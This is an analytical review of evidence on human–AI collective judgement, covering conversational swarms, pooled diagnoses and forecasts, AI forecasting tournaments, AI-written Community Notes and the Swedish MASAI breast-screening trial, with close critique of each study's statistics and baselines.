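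- For individual radiologists in the two groups combined, the table gives a sensitivity of 51.9%, although both groups scored above 63%.

None of these changes the overall picture, and the arithmetic behind 91 is consistent. They do show that a difference of one or two films is weak evidence. Rosenberg and Willcox of Unanimous AI were among the 19 authors, most of whom worked in university radiology or computer science departments.

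The model is the part of the result most likely to be outdated. Retraining alone raised its score from 70% (CheXNet) to 82% (CheXMax), a bigger gain than adding the swarms produced. By the net-gain formula for reviewers, a swarm would add less to a later model with fewer false alarms, so a hospital couldn't expect another nine points. A live version, in which the radiologists saw the model's output, might do better if they used it well, or worse if they deferred to it.

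### Knee scans at UCSF

*Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists* (Shah, Astuto Arouche Nunes and colleagues, 2022) reports a test that is closer to independent. The researchers all worked at the University of California, San Francisco, although they used Unanimous AI's platform. Three experienced radiologists and five trainees looked for damage to the meniscus, the knee's cartilage pad, on 36 MRI scans. They read the scans alone, then again as swarms 15 days later. The researchers compared the answers with what surgeons had seen inside the knee. The surgeons had found damage in 21 cases and none in 15.

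| Readers and method | Damaged knees detected | Normal knees cleared | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, majority vote | 21 of 21 | 2 of 15 | 23 of 36 |
| Radiologists, most confident answer | 20 of 21 | 5 of 15 | 25 of 36 |
| Radiologists, swarm | 19 of 21 | 8 of 15 | 27 of 36 |
| Five trainees, majority vote | 20 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 20 of 35 |
| Five trainees, swarm | 19 of 20 | 5 of 15 | 24 of 35 |
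| AI model | 21 of 21 | 2 of 15 | 23 of 36 |

(The trainees' swarm couldn't agree on one scan in the time allowed, so their rows leave it out.)

Specificity among the experienced radiologists rose from 13.3% to 53.3%, which amounts to six fewer false alarms, but the swarm also missed two more damaged knees. That is a good exchange if the main worry is unnecessary surgery, but there is no net benefit if a missed injury matters three times as much as a false alarm.

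The majority votes were also a very weak baseline. The trainees' vote identified none of the normal knees as normal, so calling every knee damaged would have scored the same. This may be partly because readers saw only one set of images from each scan, without the other views or the patient's notes. When nearly all readers lean towards finding damage, a majority vote strengthens that leaning. A swarm could help by making readers less ready to report damage, but telling them to be stricter about what counts as damage could also do this.

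The "most confident answer" is a more useful comparison. For each scan, the researchers took the answer of the reader who reported the highest confidence, which requires no interaction between readers. Among the experienced radiologists, this method closed half the gap between the majority vote and the swarm, leaving a difference of two scans.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to show a statistically significant advantage over individual reading or majority voting. The 15-day gap makes it less likely that readers remembered their earlier answers, but the swarm was still their second reading, and nobody did a second reading alone. The trainees' results suggest that larger swarms do better, although the difference of two knees could easily be chance. When three of the five trainees returned for a third reading as a smaller swarm, they identified three normal knees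 as normal instead of five. The order of the sessions does not explain the worse result, because seeing the scans an extra time should have helped them, if anything.

The same paper suggests using swarm answers as labels for training AI models. The AI model in the study had learned from labels by radiologists and trainees at the same hospital. It flagged 13 of the 15 normal knees, the same kind of mistake they made. If swarms produced better labels, a model trained on them could apply what it learned to every later scan, and the high cost of a swarm would matter less. The researchers had not yet tried this.

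### Puzzles, fantasy teams and a jar of gumballs

Swarms have done best on puzzles with a right answer that people can check. In the group-IQ study by Rosenberg and colleagues, groups of about 35 people used Thinkscape, the company's chat platform, to take Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which each question shows a visual pattern with a missing piece. The groups had four minutes per question and averaged 80.5% correct. A separate set of people who took the test alone averaged 45.7%. The gap was wider on the harder half of the questions, where the groups averaged 70.1% and the individuals 29.5%.

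The paper turns these scores into an IQ by setting the average solo test-taker at 100 and adding 15 points for each standard deviation:

100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7) / 18.6 = 128

Reporting the result as an IQ makes it easy to advertise, but a group's score is hard to interpret because IQ compares one person with other people. The same formula gave an "IQ" of 115 to a simulated vote among people who never spoke to each other.

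That simulated vote is the better comparison. The researchers drew solo test-takers at random, placed them in six small groups, and took the most popular answer in each group, then the most popular answer among the groups. This method got 64.1% right, 16 points below the real groups. This large gap probably reflects a benefit of discussion. A person who spots the rule behind a pattern can explain it, and the others can see that it works.

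This result doesn't show that the AI agents were responsible for the gain. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know whether it came from dividing people into small groups or from agents passing ideas between the rooms. Their simulation leaves out both the agents and the conversation inside each room, so it cannot separate their effects. The study lacks a comparison with ordinary five-person chats that have the agents switched off and end in a vote. The two-stage vote is also a somewhat weak baseline because it ignores the size of the majority in each group.

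Nobody can check a choice of fantasy football team until the players have played, which makes the task less like a puzzle. In the 2024 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, groups of 25 to 30 fans chose five players a week for 11 weeks on a fixed budget. The fans first chose teams alone, then as a group on Thinkscape.

| Method | Average points per week |
|---|---|
| Thinkscape group | 86.8 |
| Median individual | 77.2 |
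| Most popular player in each position | 74.2 |

The group beat both alternatives by a statistically significant margin, although on average about a third of the individual teams outscored it. The "most popular" team, made up of the most popular choice in each position, did worse than the median individual, so it is a poor measure of the wisdom of the crowd. A sensible fan who spends heavily on a quarterback saves money elsewhere, but combining choices from different fans' teams can lose that balance. In two weeks the combined team went over budget, and the researchers had to swap players. The Thinkscape group was told how much money was left before each choice. A better comparison would have been a vote on complete teams, or separate votes on each position with the same running budget.

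Even so, the choices give the swarm some support. The two methods picked the same player 40 times out of 55. In the other 15 cases, the swarm's player scored more points 13 times. The swarm had the advantage of a second look at the same information, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A demonstration with gumballs is much weaker evidence. Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, asked 241 people to estimate the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. The Thinkscape estimate had half the error of the average survey answer and also beat GPT-4, which was off by 42%. Although many people took part, there was only one jar, so each method made a single estimate, and a method can easily win once by luck.

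Earlier research at California Polytechnic State University tested small teams on social perception. The fantasy-football paper cites it as showing that swarming made teams significantly more perceptive, but gives no scores. A better swarm score also wouldn't necessarily mean that any member had become better at understanding other people, because it measures the group's answers.

### Forecasting sport

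Unanimous AI's best-known forecast came in 2016, when one of its swarms picked the first four horses in the Kentucky Derby in the right order. A single success like this proves little without a count of the failures. Someone who makes 350 forecasts, each with a one-in-500 chance of coming true by luck, has about an even chance of getting at least one right, and people will hear about that one rather than the failures.

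A complete series of forecasts is better evidence. In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), groups of about 24 baseball fans used Thinkscape to predict the winners of 59 games in 2025. The headline accuracy of 78% covers only the 27 games in which the group expected a team to win by at least 1.5 runs.

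| Forecasts | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy implied by betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 21 of 27 | 78% | 57% |
| Low confidence | 13 of 32 | 41% | 53% |
| All | 34 of 59 | 58% | about 55% |

Over the whole series, the groups correctly predicted fewer than two more games than the odds implied, a difference that luck could easily explain. The case for the swarm therefore depends on whether its confident forecasts are more accurate than its others. If they are, a user could act on the confident forecasts and ignore the rest.

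The low-confidence row is a reason for caution, because an uncertain group should do about as well as a coin toss, not noticeably worse. Schumann and colleagues suggest that these picks reflect a bias towards favourites, and that a bettor could profit by backing the other team. Bad luck in these 32 games is a simpler explanation, and if it is right, the results in the other 27 would also reflect some good luck.

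The next study could have tested this. In *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans forecast 56 NBA games over 12 weeks. The groups predicted against the spread, a handicap that bookmakers set to make both sides roughly equally good bets. They showed their confidence by wagering either 10 or 20 points. The paper sorts the games by how much the participants typed, but it doesn't report whether the groups were more accurate when they wagered more.

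The main result is that the group correctly forecast 31 of 50 games, or 62%. This excludes six games that the researchers classed as toss-ups because the group's support was almost evenly split. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 74%, which includes both the 50% expected from guessing and the 52.4% that a bettor needs to break even at standard odds. Somebody tossing a coin would get at least 31 right about 6% of the time. The paper's reported 18.4% return on bets is calculated from the same 31 wins and 19 losses, so it adds no evidence.

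Each participant also made a personal prediction before the discussion. Among the 43 people who forecast at least 12 games, average accuracy was 52%. Rosenberg and colleagues compare the groups with these individuals, but not with the most important baseline, a majority vote of the predictions they had already collected.

The Condorcet jury theorem gives an idea of how a majority vote might have done. If 27 people are each right 52% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 58% of the time. Basketball fans read the same news, so their errors will overlap and a real vote would probably do worse. But the gap between 58% and 62% is only two games in 50, and the study is far too small to detect it.

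### The claimed lead over Polymarket

Unanimous AI announced in a press release, *New Study* (2026), that its teams had outperformed the prediction market Polymarket. On such a market, people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents is a forecast of 70%. Rosenberg and colleagues report in their paper that Polymarket picked the right side of the spread in 54.8% of the same games.

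However, the paper's statistical test drops the 12 games in which participants typed least, and the groups got only five of those right. Dropping them raises the groups' accuracy from 62% to 68.4%, on 38 games. The test compares that figure with Polymarket's unfiltered 54.8% and gives a p-value of 0.062. With all 50 games included, the same test gives about 0.19, meaning that a forecaster with Polymarket's accuracy would do at least as well as the groups almost one time in five.

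Typing speed could be a sensible filter, because people may type less when they have little to contribute. But the basketball study counted characters and cut off the lowest quarter, whereas the 2025 baseball study had counted messages and divided the games at the average. When researchers can choose both the measure and the cut-off after the games, some choice will often look good. A filter fixed in advance and applied to a new season would be much more convincing.

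The figure of 54.8% is also odd, because 27 correct picks in 50 games would be 54% and 28 would be 56%. It must come from a different number of games or an unusual way of counting.

A more basic problem is that Rosenberg and colleagues treated whichever team attracted more contracts as Polymarket's pick. A prediction market's forecast is its price, and they mention that 100 shares cost roughly $49 to $51 per game. Those prices correspond to a chance of close to 50% for each side, which is what a well-set spread should produce. Scoring near-even prices as firm picks gives very little evidence of whether the market forecast badly.

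Polymarket's basketball prices seem hard to beat when they do favour a team. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) examined 3,869 markets on the winners of NBA games and found that prices before the game already closely matched how often teams won, so recalibrating them brought little improvement. Although those markets were not about the spread, they show how to compare groups with the market: the groups should state probabilities, and researchers should check whether those are closer to the results than the market's prices.

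Even if a swarm did beat a prediction market, that would not show that people need to deliberate in real time. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* describes research from a forecasting tournament in which psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that surveys could work just as well as a market.

### Adding AI agents to small groups

The baseball study of internet-searching AI agents has the best design of the company's experiments, although it tests the agents and not the swarm. Schumann and colleagues randomly gave an agent to half of the small groups forecasting each game, then switched the agents to the other groups for the next question. Groups with and without an agent therefore forecast the same games, and each group worked under both conditions, so a few easy games or one well-informed group could not produce the result.

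| Forecast | People only | People with an agent | Implied by betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team wins | 60.0% | 76.4% | 55–56% |
| Total runs above or below the bookmakers' line | 44.9% | 41.2% | 51–53% |

Groups with an agent made errors about 25% smaller when forecasting winners, a statistically significant difference. The improvement in their share of correct picks was of borderline significance. The agents made no detectable difference to forecasts of total runs. Schumann and colleagues suggest that fans knew too little about forecasting runs to use the facts they received. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results. When they analysed both kinds of forecast together, the difference between the two kinds fell just short of statistical significance.

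Comparing the groups with the betting odds is less reliable than comparing them with each other. Groups with an agent made 55 scored forecasts of winners, but these covered only about 17 games, with several groups forecasting each one. A single surprise result could make several groups right or wrong at once, yet the paper's confidence interval for the 76.4% seems to treat the forecasts as independent.

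This is evidence of augmentation on one task, but not of synergy, because the researchers did not record what the agent, or the language model behind it, would have predicted alone. In the groups without an agent, four and a half minutes of discussion did not give a handful of fans an edge over the bookmakers. Across both kinds of forecast, these groups were right 52.9% of the time, while the odds implied 53.6%.

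Even so, 77% of participants surveyed after the sessions thought their groups had made their smartest forecasts with an agent present. In the earlier experiment with an agent that only answered questions, 85% agreed that its information had made their group's decisions stronger, but that study did not properly test whether the decisions were more accurate. People's impressions may predict whether an organisation will keep using a tool, but they are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, since the agents in the forecasting sessions had no measurable effect on forecasts of total runs.

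### Agreement as the goal

When groups deliberate about questions that have no correct answer, it can be reasonable to measure agreement. The best-known example outside the swarm companies is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. People write their views on a contested political question, and the system drafts a statement that it predicts the whole group will endorse. The experiments tested whether people preferred the AI's statements and whether their views moved closer together, not whether the group reached a correct answer.

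That makes it a useful comparison for conversational swarms, which also use language models to carry views between people who disagree. A citizens' assembly on taxation might reasonably value a statement that most members can accept, but radiologists can't use the same standard because they may all agree on the wrong diagnosis. In the knee study, the swarm twice agreed that a patient's meniscus was intact when it was torn.

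## Pooling separate judgements from people and models

Pooling separate judgements is easier to run than a live swarm, and the pool can include models as well as people. Participants don't have to be online at the same time and can't talk each other into a mistake. Anyone with the separate answers and the rule for combining them can recalculate the result.

### Rules for combining answers

For a yes/no decision, the simplest rule is a majority vote. A quorum rule sets a different threshold, so a clinic that fears missing cancers could recall a woman for more tests if two of its five radiologists vote to. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) applied majority, quorum and weighted-quorum rules to mammograms. A weighted quorum counts some radiologists' votes more than others'. All three rules caught more cancers than single radiologists did,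 with fewer false alarms.

Probabilities are usually combined by taking their average or their median. The median limits the effect of one extreme answer. If three forecasters give 60%, 65% and 5%, the average is 43% and the median is 60%. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses the median to combine forecasts on yes/no questions.

An average can also give more weight to the better judge. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes software that looks for a missing corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The researchers gave the model a weight of 0.7 when they paired it with a junior doctor and 0.5 with a senior one. If the model gives a probability of 90% and the doctor 40%, the average is 75% with a junior doctor and 65% with a senior one. Senior doctors and the model together reached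 98.1% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for the doctors alone and about 97% for the model alone, a lead of roughly one case in a test of 100.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses past cases to give more weight to judges who are right when others are wrong. Every judge starts with a weight of 1. For each case a judge gets right, the weight rises by the share of the group that got it wrong. In a group of three, a judge who is the only one to get a case right gains 0.67, and no one gains anything when all three are right.

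Diagnoses are harder to pool, because doctors write their answers in free text and can name any of thousands of diseases. Software first has to recognise when two phrases mean the same disease. It can then score each disease by its place on each judge's list. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* compares three scoring rules. The 1/r rule gives a first choice 1 point, a second 1/2 and a third 1/3. The 1/r² rule gives 1, 1/4 and 1/9, and the equal-weighting rule gives every disease on the list 1 point.

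In an invented example, two physicians and a model assess a patient with chest pain who has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

| Diagnosis | Physician A | Physician B | Model | 1/r | 1/r² | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Pneumonia | 1st | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pericarditis | – | 1st | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heart attack | – | – | 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |

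A vote on first choices would end in a three-way tie between wrong answers. The 1/r rule puts the right diagnosis at the top, although nobody ranked it first, while the 1/r² rule puts it last. The 1/r rule would also pick a wrong answer, the model's first choice of a heart attack, if the model counted for more than twice as much as each physician.

### When pooling doctors works

Pooling can help even in very small groups. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined physicians' separate lists of diagnoses for online cases. Groups of two did better than individual physicians, and accuracy kept rising with group size, up to groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists also beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field.

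Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) studied breast and skin cancer detection in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, using more than 20,000 diagnoses from earlier studies. A group of doctors could outperform its best member only when the doctors were similarly accurate. If their skill differed too much, it made more sense to rely on the best one, according to *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the research.

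A majority vote can be more accurate than its best member when the members are about equally good, but less accurate when one is much better than the rest. Suppose three doctors make independent errors and are right 80%, 75% and 75% of the time. Their majority is right about 86% of the time, more often than any of them alone. If they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right about 79% of the time, because the two weaker doctors often outvote the strong one.

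A hospital can follow the advice to rely on the best doctor only if it knows who that is. A doctor who got 18 of 20 cases right may be no better than a colleague who got 16. When nobody has a long record, pooling the doctors' judgements is safer, because it usually beats relying on a doctor picked at random.

### Physicians and language models together

The study by Zöller and colleagues is the largest test of mixed groups covered here. It used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on cases with known answers. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. They learned the weights for pooling the diagnoses on a fifth of the cases and tested the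 pools on the rest. Several of the researchers work for the platform.

Adding a model to one physician or to a group made the pooled diagnosis more accurate in nearly all comparisons. Pooling a model's diagnoses with those of a single physician improved on the model alone for all five models, although four of them were better than the average physician. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved accuracy more than adding another physician.

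This is because people and models miss different diagnoses. The paper's figures give the share of cases in which each judge listed the right diagnosis among the top five.

| Who made the list | Right diagnosis on the list |
|---|---|
| One physician, on average | 51% |
| One model | 46% to 66%, depending on the model |
| Five physicians, pooled | 78% |

When a model left out the right diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. Even the best model missed the diagnosis in 34 of every 100 cases. One physician could supply it in at least 10 of those, and five pooled physicians in at least 18. A single model could add less to the five physicians, who missed the diagnosis in 22 of every 100 cases. It listed the diagnosis in 4 to 7 of those (17% to 32%).

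These percentages are somewhat biased towards the models, because each model had to name five diseases while a physician could stop after one. But the physicians contributed more than extra guesses. In 20% to 26% of the cases that a model missed entirely, an individual physician put the right diagnosis first.

Adding the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, also tended to help a little. That seems to contradict the finding by Kurvers and colleagues that a group needs members of similar skill. The weights explain part of the difference, since a weak model counts for less. The kind of question probably matters more. Two judges who are both wrong on a yes/no question must give the same answer, but with tens of thousands of possible diseases, wrong answers tend to be spread across many diseases while correct answers all name the same one. Zöller and colleagues found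 that when a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom named the same disease, and that two models did so more often.

The gain in a hospital would probably be smaller. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over common, simple ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they found as a likely upper limit. The models are also old, and the best of them gained the least from adding people, so a 2026 model that misses fewer diagnoses should gain even less. How much less depends on whether physicians catch the diagnoses that newer models still miss, which only a new test could measure.

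Cost is another obstacle, since few patients can get opinions from five physicians. Zöller and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which a second physician gives an opinion only if the first disagrees with the models or has low confidence. This would save most of the labour but, like using a model as second reader, would miss errors that the first physician and the models share.

### Forecasts by people and machines

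IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested pools of human and machine forecasts in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition before language models could forecast. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports on one entrant, SAGE, whose 1,085 users forecast 398 real events over eight months. SAGE showed people machine forecasts as a starting point and also added these forecasts to the pool, with weights that depended partly on each forecaster's skill.

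The full SAGE system was more accurate than a version with no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine's figures also did better than those who saw only historical data. SAGE's main result is evidence that machine forecasts help people, but it leaves open whether people improved on the machine forecasts. That question is more pressing now that the machines are much better. *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (2024) describes a second entrant, MATRICS, with much the same design as SAGE.

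A crowd can also consist entirely of language models, but how well it appears to perform depends on what it is compared with. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. (A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09, and lower is better.) The average of the models' forecasts had a Brier score about twice as high as a prediction market's. An earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues had found no significant difference between a crowd of models and a human crowd. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* points out that the human crowd in that study consisted of volunteers who each forecast once, whereas a market combines the knowledge of people who keep trading and have money at stake.

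Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so adding another similar model to a pool improves its forecasts little. Their best pools combined accurate models that differed from one another. Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because its forecasts were less like the others'.

### Tournaments in 2026

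Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots cannot copy them. A negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026) gives the latest figures in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant win for people |
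|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The professionals have never lost, but their lead in the last two seasons is too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did by summer. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth in the cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants.

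The tournaments also support the advice to pool judges of similar skill. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

Other evidence of parity is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accuracy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that an AI that follows market prices will simply move when the market does. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, so it has a stake in the dispute, but its objection deserves an answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, explains that about half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and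 forecasting platforms. An AI that copies a market price uses the judgement of the people who set it, so a pool that includes both the AI's forecast and the market price counts those people twice.

Good Judgment also cites the "large margin" by which Metaculus's professionals had beaten the bots. That described the tournaments up to mid-2025, but the two seasons in 2026 have made it out of date.

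### Whether people still add accuracy

People do not become useless to a pool as soon as a model matches them. If two forecasters are equally accurate and make partly different errors, their average is better than either. Even a less accurate person can help. For numerical estimates with no consistent bias, adding some weight for the person improves on the model alone if

correlation between their errors < model's typical error / person's typical error

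Suppose the model's typical error is 10 points, the person's is 15, and the correlation between their errors is 0.4. The person can help because this correlation is below the limit of 10/15, or 0.67. With the best weights, about 80% on the model and 20% on the person, the typical error falls from 10 points to 9.6. A plain average would raise it to 10.5. As models become more accurate relative to people, people can contribute less, and a pool that gives them too much weight soon does worse than the model alone.

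*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on the prospects of new ventures in which the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better alone than when its forecasts were pooled with those of the best human expert. It also beat a pool of the three best models, a pool of all 20 models and a pool of everyone. The comparison is a little unfair to pooling, because the researchers identified the best model after the results were in, when luck may have helped it come first, whereas an organisation has to choose its model beforehand.

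In other settings, a weaker forecaster still contributes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the human consensus on busy prediction markets, but different enough to be useful alongside it.

Metaculus's spring results suggest that the best people and the best bots may also complement each other. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the totals were almost level. The bots did somewhat better on numerical questions and worse on the others, although these samples are small. Metaculus's analysis scores the two teams against each other without pooling their forecasts, so it can't show whether a mixed team would have beaten both.

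The human forecasts in such a pool are also becoming less independent. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professional forecasters use language models too, and cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. To get the benefit of a mixed pool, an organisation might therefore have to ask its human forecasters to commit to an answer before consulting a model, even if that makes each of them less accurate.

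### Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses pooling on a large scale. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate how helpful the notes are. AI systems may now write notes too. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) explains that notes by people and by AI enter the same pool, and only human ratings decide which ones appear. People are in the loop in the strict sense, because no note appears without their ratings.

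The pooling rule is unusual. A majority vote would let the larger political camp decide, so X uses a "bridging" algorithm, which shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, the algorithm explains each rating as

rating = rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The note-ranking algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and a note needs a high enough helpfulness score to appear. Suppose 90 of 100 raters belong to one camp and 10 to the other. One note is rated helpful by 80% of the large camp and 10% of the small one, while another is rated helpful by 60% of both. The first would win a simple vote by 73% to 60%. If the two camps' viewpoints are +1 and −1, the algorithm attributes much of the first note's support to viewpoint and gives it a helpfulness score of 45%, the midpoint of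 its two approval rates. The second note scores 60% and ranks higher.

A field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), compared notes by a language model with notes by people.

| Result | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful, so shown | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated unhelpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median time until rated helpful | 7.4 hours | 5.9 hours |

Human notes succeeded more often, but the AI had a higher success rate than about 85% of individual human writers, most of whom seldom get a note shown. The AI was also at a disadvantage because it submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. The difference in speed narrowly missed statistical significance. Either way, six or seven hours is a long wait for a post that spreads within minutes.

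The clearest benefit is wider coverage. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported 86% growth in the number of helpful notes shown. Most of the successful AI notes were on posts where no person had proposed a note. Human notes still did well on fast-moving topics and on topics that require a sense of context.

This kind of growth puts pressure on the volunteer raters, because an AI can write notes faster than people can read them, and every poor note takes up their attention. X's developers therefore use one model to pick out posts worth a note and another to delete weak drafts before anyone rates them. This saves the raters effort, but they can judge only the notes that get past these models.

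None of these figures measures whether the notes are true. Agreement between opposing camps is a reasonable sign of fairness, but both camps can share a false belief, and a correct note on a divisive subject may never win approval from both. The AI writers also learn partly from past ratings, so they may become better at winning approval without becoming more accurate. Independently checking a random sample of notes, including those that never appeared, would test accuracy more directly.

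### Reasons, responsibility and shared errors

A pooled answer leaves out the reasons behind each judgement. If one doctor puts the chance of cancer at 90% because of a shadow on the scan, and another puts it at 10% because an old scan shows the same shadow, the average is 50%, which neither believes. If they talked, the first doctor would learn about the old scan, and that would probably settle the matter. This is the best argument for using a swarm instead of an average, and it applies when people hold different facts that others can check.

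As with a swarm, nobody in the pool is responsible for the decision. Zöller and colleagues propose giving the pooled list to the physician in charge as advice, and say that experiments have yet to test whether this would make the final diagnosis more accurate. The physician could ignore good advice or accept bad advice, so measuring the pool's accuracy would not establish the accuracy of the final diagnosis.

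Shared errors, such as those of models that learned from similar data, are the hardest limit of pooling to detect, because a pool whose members all make the same mistake looks confident. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting, recommends that researchers report how varied the models in a group are and how much their evidence overlaps. It also describes a study in which discussion improved forecasts when the models were different, but not when they were copies of the same model.

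The errors that people and models share can include prejudice. Zöller and colleagues did not test whether pooling reduces bias against particular groups of patients, and they warn that it could amplify biases that physicians and models have in common. Weighting judgements by each judge's overall accuracy would offer little protection, because a judge can be accurate on average while doing badly on a small group.

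## Field trials and records of deployed systems

Breast screening is the best-tested case of AI working beside people in routine use. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. But radiologists are scarce, and more than 99% of the women they screen have no cancer. Screening programmes therefore want to know whether AI can do some of the reading without missing more cancers.

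### The Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading of their mammograms. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the AI-supported method in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. If it was 8 or more, they read the images first without the software's marks on suspicious areas, then with them.

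An interim analysis covered the first 39,996 women in the AI group. It shows how well the score sorted them.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

(The software failed to score another 306 mammograms.)

The software also flagged 490 of the highest-scoring mammograms as extra high risk. Under the trial's rules, radiologists were supposed to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 189 women, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have increased total recalls by about a third. The interim analysis can't show how many of the other 301 women had cancer.

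Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, give the screening results for the whole trial.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms hardly changed. If a radiologist does 50 readings an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, this saves about 970 hours of the radiologist's time.

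Finding more cancers is useful only if it spares women from illness later, so the trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Women screened with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 without it, or about 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18.

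The researchers decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the saved work. The upper limit of 1.18 is just inside that margin, so the trial met its target. The cancer news site ecancer reported that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial doesn't establish this, because its results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

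AI support led to 76 more cancers being found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years without it. Some may have been growing slowly and would have been found later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them would have led to unnecessary treatment. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do, although about half of these were high-grade.

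Much of the trial's gain in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, depends on the extra cancers found at screening, whose importance is still uncertain. If AI-supported reading had found only 262 cancers at screening, with the same 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 76%.

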